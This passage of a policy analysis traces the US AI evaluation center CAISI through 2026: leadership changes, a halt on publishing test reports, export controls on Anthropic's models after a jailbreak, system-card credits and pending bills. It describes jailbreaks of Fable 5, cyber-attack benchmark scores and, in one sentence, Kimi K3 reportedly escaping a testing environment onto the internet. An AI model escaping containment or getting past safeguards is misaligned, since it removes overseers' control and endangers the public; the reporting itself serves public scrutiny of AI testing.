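Those officials could already give the center more money. IFP estimates that about 70% of NIST's research account is flexible, and suggests that Commerce could also draw on its Nonrecurring Expenses Fund, which usually provides tens of millions of dollars a year for one-time investments. Other agencies could pay the center for tests or lend it staff. The increase requested for 2027 equals less than 2% of the laboratories' 2026 budget. Lutnick and NIST's leaders could have sought that amount without waiting for a new act, though they would probably have needed the appropriators' consent to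 exceed "up to $10,000,000" by so much.

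## Changes of director and unpublished test reports in 2026

CAISI's budget barely changed in 2026, but it lost two directors between April and July. In June, White House officials told it to stop publishing reports on its tests.

### Four days in April

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, was due to run CAISI from April but held the job for only four days. According to MeriTalk, his LinkedIn profile shows him on Anthropic's technical staff from December 2024, so he came almost directly from a company whose models CAISI tests.

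The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department selected someone else while Burns was still being onboarded. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that Burns had to leave after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer also reports that the White House intervened, partly because it disliked the company.

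These accounts are consistent if the White House objected and Commerce then made the change. They also suggest that Commerce had chosen Burns without consulting the White House closely, since his last job was publicly known.

The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year it had designated the company a supply chain risk, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

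Critics of the removal could say that CAISI lost a capable evaluator for political reasons. Transformer calls Burns "highly respected". Most people who know how the most advanced models work learned it at a handful of companies, so CAISI has few experts to choose from if a job at one of those companies disqualifies a candidate.

But Burns would also have overseen tests of models from Anthropic, his former employer, soon after leaving and when the government was most worried about one of them, Mythos. Federal ethics rules bar officials from matters in which they have a financial interest, and normally keep them out of matters involving a former employer for a year. Burns could have sold any shares he held and left Anthropic's tests to a colleague, but then CAISI's director would have had no say over some of its most important work.

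A conflict of interest probably doesn't explain the removal, though it was a fair concern. The department gave a different reason, and the usual remedy for a conflict was recusal. CAISI also tests OpenAI's models, yet it kept Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. His case is not quite the same, because he had left OpenAI years earlier.

No statute protects the director, so Commerce could replace Burns without showing cause. White House aides cannot themselves dismiss a Commerce employee, but the President can dismiss the Secretary, who therefore has a strong reason to listen to them.

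### Chris Fall and the acting director

Commerce replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He had then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a technology research nonprofit, according to MeriTalk. Fall had long experience managing government science but did not come from an AI company.

On July 20, about three months after Fall took over, Commerce confirmed that he was resigning. A department official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. That is hard to reconcile with the department's April statement, which called him "the next Director" and praised the leadership he would bring. Commerce was also still looking for a successor, although it would have had three months to find one if it had planned a short appointment.

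In an August letter, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wrote that public reporting showed the White House had "abruptly ousted" both men (Khanna (2026)). The reporting supports this for Burns, but Axios and The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* report only that Fall resigned. Commerce gave no reason for his resignation.

Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, became the center's acting director. He had been NIST's director only since June 30. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the center still had none on November 8, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

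Commerce can keep an acting director at CAISI indefinitely. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act limits how long an acting official may serve, usually to 210 days, but it covers only posts that require Senate confirmation, and the CAISI director's post does not.

Having Raman run both NIST and the center removes a possible check. A separate director could disagree with the head of NIST about a test result, and the disagreement might leave a written record or reach Congress. Raman also has the rest of NIST to run, so the center gets only part of his attention.

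ABC News mentions other departures from the center but doesn't identify them. Christiano was still there in the summer, when Transformer described the office and Fall was in charge. Turnover was also high among other AI officials in Washington. David Sacks, for example, had given up his role as the White House's "AI czar".

### What the center published

Before June 2026, most of CAISI's published evaluations concerned Chinese models. NIST's website lists reports on DeepSeek's models from 2025 and on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026. In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American ones. CAISI also published guidance, including a paper on the statistics of model evaluations and another on monitoring AI systems after release.

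CAISI published far less about American models. The list includes a pre-release test of a model, run jointly with the UK institute, but that dates from the AISI period. By May 5, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that companies had not released. Most of its findings had therefore gone unpublished before anyone ordered a halt.

CAISI's July report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is the fullest example of the center's method. It appeared after the halt but uses several of the same tests as the earlier reports. GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, is open-weight, so anyone can download it. The staff ran it on servers the center rented instead of using Z.ai's service. They first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to make sure they had set the model up correctly.

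They then gave GLM-5.2 and other models the same tests. For the tests of ability, they used versions of the American models with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower the scores. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turning 41 known browser flaws into attacks | 21.4 | — | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
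| CTF-Archive: 285 hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SMT 2025: school competition mathematics | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

The mathematics and science tests no longer separate these models much. The hacking and programming tests do.

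The center also combines results from many tests into a single scale using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. On this scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time (odds of 10 to 1). GLM-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before it.

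Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, so developers can't train their models on the answers. A buyer who has only a company's own figures would not see this gap.

Z.ai published no results on how well GLM-5.2's safeguards work, so a buyer could not learn this from the company either. The model refused most openly malicious questions about cyberattacks, but it never refused to help on ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step.

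### The page removed in May

On May 5, CAISI announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Reuters reported that by Monday, May 11, the link to the Commerce Department's announcement led to an error message, and later to CAISI's main page (Rozen, 2026, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). The department and the White House did not immediately reply to its questions.

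An article reposted by MEXC dates the page's removal to Friday, May 8, and, citing the Washington Post, attributes it to feeling within the White House. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that CAISI's staff were told to take the page down but not why.

Little of the removed text was secret. It said that developers often provided CAISI with models that had reduced or no safeguards, and that the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. News outlets had already covered the agreements, and the companies' identities were already public. None of these accounts suggests that the administration canceled the agreements.

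Officials were arguing over who should test advanced models. The Commerce Department wanted to keep its voluntary civilian program, while the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, proposed a large evaluation center under the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials replied that companies would stop cooperating with a program run by intelligence agencies, The Next Web reported. An announcement of CAISI's new agreements would have helped Commerce in that dispute, which may be why someone wanted it removed.

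The department could remove the page on its own authority because it controls its website and no law required it to announce the agreements.

### The halt in June

On June 2, Trump signed an executive order that set up a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models. According to the Brennan Center, the order gave the job to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, all of which are outside the Commerce Department.

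A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's summary of the story names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing results with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda, which neither confirms nor denies the instruction.

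Cairncross's legal authority over CAISI is doubtful. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) explains that Congress created his office to solve a coordination problem. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department. His instruction to stop publishing test results probably worked because Commerce accepted it, or because everyone assumed the President agreed. No law requires CAISI to publish its results, so the instruction broke no law.

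The center continued to publish some research in 2026, although several later accounts, including the Associated Press story in November, say that it stopped. CAISI (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17, less than six weeks after the Journal's story. On July 23 it published a test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 conducted jointly with the UK institute. NIST's website also lists an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, and newer guidance on handling incidents.

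One part of the Kimi K3 test simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

So if there was a complete halt, it lasted a few weeks. But all three of these evaluations are of Chinese models. Officials may have lifted the halt only for Chinese models, or CAISI may have gone back to publishing little about American ones.

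### Questions from Congress

The first request came from Senator Ted Budd, a Republican. On June 26, he wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about the reported halt and asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). His argument was about competition with China. CAISI had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models, and he thought open findings helped the country's AI researchers. He did not write to the Commerce Secretary, who is formally in charge of CAISI.

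CAISI released its GLM-5.2 report three weeks later. Budd's letter may have helped, but the timing alone doesn't show it.

Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Secretary Lutnick on August 13. He asked for the specific justifications for removing the two directors, taking down the page and blocking the reports. He also asked how Commerce would respond to Kimi K3, which had reportedly escaped from a testing environment onto the open internet, and whether CAISI would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda. He wanted answers by September 1.

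In November the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. It sent a general statement about Trump's new "Super Intelligence Force" instead, ABC News reported.

A single senator or the senior minority member of a committee can use letters like these to ask a department for an explanation but can't compel one. That takes a subpoena, which normally needs the majority's support.

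### Reasons for withholding reports

Security is the reason with the most official backing. The Journal linked the halt to fears that people would use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Under the June order, the director of the NSA decides when to share the classified assessments with AI developers and researchers, according to Senator Ted Budd's office. A detailed account of how a model broke into a system could help an attacker.

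This can justify leaving out methods, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold overall scores. The UK institute has published its cyber evaluations of both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. CAISI itself printed Mythos Preview's hacking scores in July, in its report on GLM-5.2, and it is hard to see why publishing them six weeks earlier, in June, would have been dangerous.

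CAISI has good reason to keep some results private to protect companies' confidential information. A firm that lends it an unreleased model doesn't want competitors to read about it, and CAISI will need the firm's cooperation again. The federal law on cooperative research agreements also forbids agencies to disclose a partner's trade secrets, and lets them protect some results of the joint work for up to five years. This may explain why so few of the 40 evaluations are public. But it doesn't explain a general halt in June, since companies needed secrecy just as much in May, and it can't apply to Chinese models that anyone may download.

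There is better evidence that the halt was a matter of policy. According to the Journal, officials imposed it while they put the new order into effect, after weeks of dispute over which agency should lead. The quiet removal of the page in May is consistent with that dispute. An administration setting up a new testing system might reasonably want to avoid publishing contradictory federal results. But the same power would let officials hold back a report that embarrassed an American company or the President, and outsiders could not tell why it had been withheld.

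### Withheld, altered or never made

There is more evidence that officials withheld CAISI's findings than that they interfered with them in any other way. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, but the White House did not deny the story, and two members of Congress from different parties wrote letters about it. However, none of these accounts identifies a finished report that CAISI would have released without the order. The GLM-5.2 assessment, the first to appear afterward, came out nine days after it was completed, which is not a long delay.

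There is no evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but ABC News reports that critics fear the center's results "could be altered or muted" in future to please the industry, now that staff have a closer relationship with the White House. Two small changes in the published reports are unexplained. GLM-5.2 scores 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report but 24% in the joint report six days later, and the joint report's page is marked "Updated August 12, 2026" with no explanation of what changed. Different test settings could easily explain the difference in scores, and the joint results were preliminary. This White House would also be unlikely to ask for a higher score for a Chinese model. Even so, a public record of corrections would let readers see what was changed.

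Missing results are hardest to trace when CAISI may never have run the tests. Trump's AI Action Plan directed the center to study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points and, "as appropriate", to publish the results. CAISI had done this for DeepSeek, but its GLM-5.2 report covers only general ability, hacking, security and safeguards. Khanna calls the omission of propaganda a "refusal to publish", which assumes that CAISI ran the tests. It may instead have dropped them because its staff of about 30 had more urgent work.

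An order not to publish can also discourage testing. Staff have less reason to spend weeks on a report if they expect nobody outside the government to read it, and a director who saw what happened to Burns has reason to avoid tests that might annoy the White House. Congress would have no document to request that recorded either effect.

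## The center's part in federal decisions and its move toward the White House in 2026

As far as outsiders can tell, CAISI had only a small part in each of two major decisions the administration made about American models in the summer of 2026. The administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 so severely that the company withdrew them, and it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. While CAISI's public reports were on hold, it could still send test results to other agencies, which might have influenced what the government did.

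### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 9, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that blocked dangerous work in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to organizations it trusted to use the model for defending software.

Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what followed. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes.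 A letter from Lutnick, which arrived just after 5 p.m., required government approval before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

Ten days earlier, Trump's executive order on advanced AI had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Lutnick relied on export control law instead. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" because it used powers that Congress never designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

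Officials gave several reasons for the controls. They considered Amazon's findings "proof" of a national security problem, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, citing Politico. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the warning (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, a source told Albergotti (2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. CAISI's tests could have helped with the concern about Amazon's findings, but not with the others.

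### What CAISI tested

CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Chris Fall, then its director, was briefed on the model's capabilities, according to Transformer. Neither CAISI nor Anthropic has published what those early tests covered or found. Transformer calls CAISI "only peripherally involved" and attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, David Sacks, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick.

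Politico lists National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the Commerce official in charge of export controls among the officials who took part in the discussions, but does not list Fall. Transformer repeats Politico's list. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, when the models were already offline.

CAISI could have helped settle the main technical dispute, whether the jailbreak gave people anything they couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic later tested this, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities. Amazon had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one of them, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in this result, so an independent check would have been valuable. CAISI regularly runs the same hacking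 tests on several companies' models, but it could hardly have done so in 90 minutes.

CAISI had more influence on the decision to lift the controls than on the decision to impose them. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after Anthropic had pulled the models, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier (a program that screens requests), which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong".

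Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. CAISI's tests were presumably part of that analysis. It is unclear how much the tests mattered because, according to Transformer, Bessent and Wiles were also pressing Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

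Lutnick had restricted the models partly because someone had bypassed their old safeguards, yet his department's testers at CAISI reportedly thought those safeguards were very good. These judgments are hard to reconcile but not strictly contradictory, since strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap. CAISI has not published its assessment, and the public knows of it only through the company that benefits from it.

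### The delay of GPT-5.6

Much less is known about GPT-5.6. Transformer reports that the administration delayed the model and then approved it, and that CAISI was again only peripherally involved. Transformer does not say who made either decision, when, or under what law.

OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26, according to the security company NeuralTrust. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated July 9. The delay may have fallen between those dates, but companies also release models in stages for their own reasons.

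OpenAI rated all three versions of GPT-5.6 as "High" risk in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, which is below its top level, "Critical". An independent check of those ratings would have helped whoever approved the release, but there is no public account of whether CAISI provided one.

The administration may not have needed a formal order. Anthropic's models were still under export controls when the preview began, and OpenAI had good reason to cooperate with a request to wait. If OpenAI waited because officials asked it to, the administration controlled the release of a major model without a public decision to compare with CAISI's results.

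### The system cards

A system card is the report a developer publishes about a new model's abilities, risks and tests. Transformer found that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. The table of contents of OpenAI's card for its previous model, GPT-5.5, lists a section on each institute's cybersecurity tests.

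| System card | Tests credited to the UK institute | Tests credited to CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Cybersecurity, safeguards, alignment, monitorability | No section under its name |
| GPT-5.6 | At least alignment and monitorability | No vulnerabilities, according to Transformer |

Alignment tests check for behavior the developer did not intend, and monitorability is how well people can follow a model's reasoning to catch such behavior.

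The UK institute's most important finding about Fable 5 concerned its safeguards. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the institute reports that its testers found a jailbreak within a few hours that worked on single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they had jailbreaks that sometimes let the model carry out several steps of an attack. They could not reliably get it to complete a long attack, and they were still testing when Anthropic released the model.

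The institute also measured what early versions of Mythos 5 could do with simulated networks:

- In a simulated attack on a company network, "The Last Ones", the model succeeded in six of ten attempts, the same as the earlier Mythos Preview.
- In "Doing Life", a similar network with basic defenses, no model finished. The best reached step 21 of 23, and Mythos 5 got that far more consistently than any other.
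- In "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, Mythos 5 failed. Mythos Preview had succeeded in three of ten attempts.

These are measurements of ability rather than flaws in a product, so the number of vulnerabilities depends on what one includes. For Fable 5's safeguards, the count is one line of attack, which the UK testers kept extending.

CAISI may have contributed to the card anonymously. An unnamed "additional external partner" tested Fable 5's final safeguards for Anthropic with 30 public jailbreaks and found that the model complied with none of the harmful single requests. The partner judged the safeguards the most robust of any model it had tested, which is close to CAISI's reported opinion, but the description could fit many organizations. Anthropic listed only minor corrections in its June 25 update to the card, so CAISI's testing after the controls did not lead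 to a new section.

### Why CAISI is missing

Lack of access is among the least likely explanations for CAISI's absence. CAISI had agreements with both companies and appears to have tested Anthropic's model. The UK institute's access was no more secure. In September, Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

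CAISI's small budget explains more. The UK institute has more than three times as many staff, so it can study alignment and monitorability as well as hacking. CAISI also can't match the companies' own testing. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. If an A100 rents for $1 to $2 an hour, that would cost $0.7 million to $1.4 million, roughly what CAISI might spend on computing in a year. But CAISI had the same budget when OpenAI credited its tests of GPT-5.5, so money alone can't explain why its name disappeared.

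CAISI has no section on alignment or monitorability because its mandate is to concentrate on demonstrable national security risks. Cybersecurity is one of those risks, however, and the UK institute's jailbreak appeared in that area. Trump's June 2 order had also assigned the classified measurement of hacking abilities to other agencies, which may have made CAISI's results less important to officials.

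Secrecy is the explanation that best fits the timing. The report that officials had told CAISI to pause its publications appeared about a week after the June 2 order, close to the date on Anthropic's card. A pause on CAISI's own reports would not necessarily prevent a company from quoting its results, but CAISI's staff might have been reluctant to allow it. Anthropic did report CAISI's favorable opinion at the end of June, so the secrecy was not complete. If companies can publicize the center's favorable findings while it is barred from publishing critical ones, the public will get a flattering picture of their models.

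Anthropic has since promised "designated government partners" earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to work alongside them, and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing. If the government designates CAISI as a partner, this would help an office with a tiny computing budget. It would also make CAISI depend on a company it evaluates for the resources to carry out those evaluations.

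Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a standard for rating jailbreaks. Writing such standards is CAISI's job, but the companies are leading this effort. The standard would score how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. With such a scale in June, Commerce could have asked CAISI to score Amazon's discovery before Lutnick acted.

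### Shared control since April

White House officials may have shared control of CAISI for months before this became public. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that a senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to co-manage it in about April 2026. Collin Burns lost the director's job in April, after four days.

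It is not clear whether Kratsios and Cairncross accepted, or what co-managing meant in practice. If they did, that would help explain how Cairncross could tell CAISI to stop publishing in June, despite his doubtful legal authority over it. The Commerce official had a reason to present the White House's role as something Lutnick had offered freely.

An Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November calls the center "an independent division of the Commerce Department". That is wrong if "independent" refers to its legal position, because the center is a unit of NIST under the Secretary's control. Lutnick could therefore offer two White House officials a role in managing it without a vote in Congress or even a public order.

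White House officials disagreed over who should handle AI. During the dispute over Fable 5, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Cairncross and Fall both held technical meetings in Washington that week, so any shared management had not produced a single channel for technical advice.

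### A new name and a new task force

On September 29, at a meeting with technology executives, Trump said that the government would be "officially renaming" AI and that someone would sign a document to announce it (IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026)). The document was Executive Order 14434, issued the same day. By October 12 Reuters was calling the center CAISSI, but Commerce seems to have made no separate announcement like Lutnick's in June 2025, and the exact date of the center's change of name is unclear.

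The new label was part of an effort to improve AI's public image, according to *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026). Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts call it more aspirational than accurate. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, while CAISSI tests companies' current models. The new name apparently didn't change the center's tasks, so it matters less than the 2025 renaming, which came with a new mandate. It does show that the President's wording can change a technical office's name within days.

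On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). That month he also made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his "AI czar", to coordinate federal efforts to keep the country's lead in AI. The appointment gave the head of the intelligence agencies a leading role in AI policy, but it did not create the intelligence-run testing center that Cairncross's office had proposed in May.

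### Three officials and an informal line

On October 12, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The report did not name the officials. CAISSI probably has about 30 employees, so the move would remove about a tenth of its staff and perhaps most of its senior leadership.

Four weeks later, two former government officials described a looser arrangement to the Associated Press, saying that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to an unnamed White House office. This could be a milder form of the October plan or a first step toward it. Neither story establishes that anyone has moved.

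NIST was still publishing for the center on November 24, when it released the draft guidelines, so any change in the reporting line had not stopped all of the center's public work.

An informal reporting line to the White House lets officials there influence the center while Commerce remains officially responsible for it. Raman, the acting director, still formally reports to Lutnick. If a White House official asked for a change to a test report, Congress might question Commerce, which could say that it hadn't requested the change.

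### Coordination or control

A White House official defended the October plan to The Information, saying that coordination problems with Commerce showed a need to bring the center's leaders closer to White House decisions on AI. The events of June support this argument. The center had access to Fable 5 and people who knew how to test it, yet senior officials decided within hours on the basis of a report from Amazon. If someone from the center had been in the room, they could at least have told the officials what its own tests had found.

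Other supporters, whom the Associated Press does not name, say that closeness to the President could bring the center prominence and perhaps more money. Greater prominence is plausible, but more money is less certain because the center's funds would still come through NIST's appropriation. Kratsios, one of the center's two prospective supervisors, did tell Congress in July that it could use more resources.

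An evaluator can be close to political leaders and still report unwelcome results, as the UK institute shows. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from a British intelligence agency, Transformer reports. Yet the institute published its jailbreak of Fable 5 in Anthropic's system card.

Critics fear that the White House will politicize the center's work and mute findings that the technology industry dislikes. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" who would serve the public. The White House is not known to have changed a result, but Cairncross reportedly had a role in stopping CAISI's publications, which gives the fear a specific basis. Moving the center's senior staff under him would give him direct control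 over people he could previously reach only through Commerce.

The White House also has its own policy to defend. In September, Trump asked leading AI companies to join a voluntary safety pact based on "tremendous self-policing", and his administration has not said how it will check whether they comply. CAISSI would be the obvious office to do that, but its senior staff would then have to tell the White House whether the President's pact was working.

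## What the 2026 bills would and would not secure

In early December 2026 the evaluator still has no statute, so the White House could take over its senior staff without a vote in Congress. Members of Congress have put forward at least seven proposals this year to establish the office, enlarge it or set up a regulator beside it:

| Proposal | Main purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | Puts the center into law within NIST | In the Senate Commerce Committee since February 26 |
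| American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516) | Broad AI bill that opens with a section on the center | In several House committees |
| Great American AI Act | Moves the center out of NIST and gives it oversight of auditors | Discussion draft from June 4; sponsors never introduced it whole |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Puts the center into law within NIST | House Science Committee approved it 29–0 in late June |
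| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Creates a new AI regulator in Commerce | In two House committees since July 23; one sponsor has since revised it |
| SAFE AI Act | Sets binding safety standards, with government testing | Draft text published December 2 |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before companies release advanced models | Introduced in the Senate December 3 |

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, will expire. Democrats will control the next Congress, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), so they will decide which of these ideas Congress considers again.

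### The House bill, clause by clause

H.R. 9363 has advanced furthest of the bills that would establish the evaluator. Its terms appear in a committee draft dated June 16, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). According to the U.S. House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill two days later with Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, and three other Republicans, including Brian Babin, who chairs the Science Committee.

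The Commerce Secretary, acting through the under secretary who runs NIST, would have 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in NIST. The center would measure the risks of AI systems, help companies and agencies share information about them, and "ensure continued leadership" by the United States in AI research, development and evaluation. Assigning it this last task would write into law the conflict in Lutnick's 2025 mandate between testing American models and promoting them.

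The bill improves on the 2024 House bill by making testing a duty. The director "shall" evaluate advanced models from American companies and from foreign adversaries, and set up a process for voluntary agreements covering both classified and unclassified tests. But the bill doesn't define which models count. It gives the under secretary, acting through the director, 180 days to publish a definition of a "covered frontier system", and a superior who wanted fewer tests could press for a narrow one.

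The Secretary, acting through the under secretary, would appoint the director within three months. The director must have the experience and qualifications to do the job, but the bill does not specify a field of expertise. It also sets no term, no grounds for dismissal and no deadline for filling a later vacancy.

The Secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules on appointment and pay, at salaries up to the Vice President's, about $290,000. That salary is well above the top of the ordinary federal scale, so it would help the center recruit senior researchers. But the limit of 15 applies to personnel appointed "under this subsection", which also covers the center's ordinary employees, so a literal reading would cap the whole staff at about half its probable present size. Obernolte treats the limit as applying only to experts, which is surely what the drafters meant,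 but a Secretary who wanted a smaller office could cite the literal wording.

The director would have to publish standards, guidelines and best practices, after consulting AI developers, but not evaluations of models, which the director "may" release. Anything a company shares with the director would be exempt from public-records requests, and the center would need the company's consent to make it public.

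This would preserve the pattern of 2026, when the center's detailed public reports were about Chinese models. The center doesn't need consent to report on a model that anyone can download. A useful report on an unreleased American model would almost certainly draw on material supplied by its developer, who could then object to the report.

The bill would give the director direct access to the White House. The Executive Office of the President would have to include the director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy, and the director could send assessments to the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) without going through the Secretary. The director would have no equivalent right to send them to Congress. Instead, the Secretary would report to two congressional committees each year on the center's budget, priorities and staff shortages.

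The director would get no regulatory or enforcement power, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use what a company shares to regulate the company's related activities. If this ban had been in force in June 2026, it could have left the government freer to act on a tip from an investor than on its own tests. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, told the government about the way around Fable 5's safeguards, so Commerce could still have acted on that information. If the center had found the same flaw using material from Anthropic, Anthropic could have argued that Commerce had to ignore it.

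The statute would expire five years after enactment, although the bill authorizes money through fiscal 2032. If the President signed the bill this month, the center would lose its legal basis in December 2031, a few months into that fiscal year. The Commerce Department could then keep the center open without the statute, as it does now.

Under the draft bill, the Secretary "may" study whether to move the center elsewhere in Commerce or make it a separate agency within the department. The study is optional, although Transformer describes the bill as calling for it. Either option would keep the center under the Secretary's authority.

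The draft also lacks the 2024 House bill's scientific integrity clause, the only clause in either 2024 bill that directly addressed interference with findings.

The House Science Committee amended the bill before approving it, but apparently left these terms alone. It said Obernolte's substitute text made "conforming and technical changes". The three other amendments it adopted would have the center develop standards for AI agents, research ways to explain how AI systems reach their results, and assess trends in AI that does AI research by itself. The center would therefore have more work, with the same money and the same dependence on the Secretary.

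### The House's $20 million ceiling

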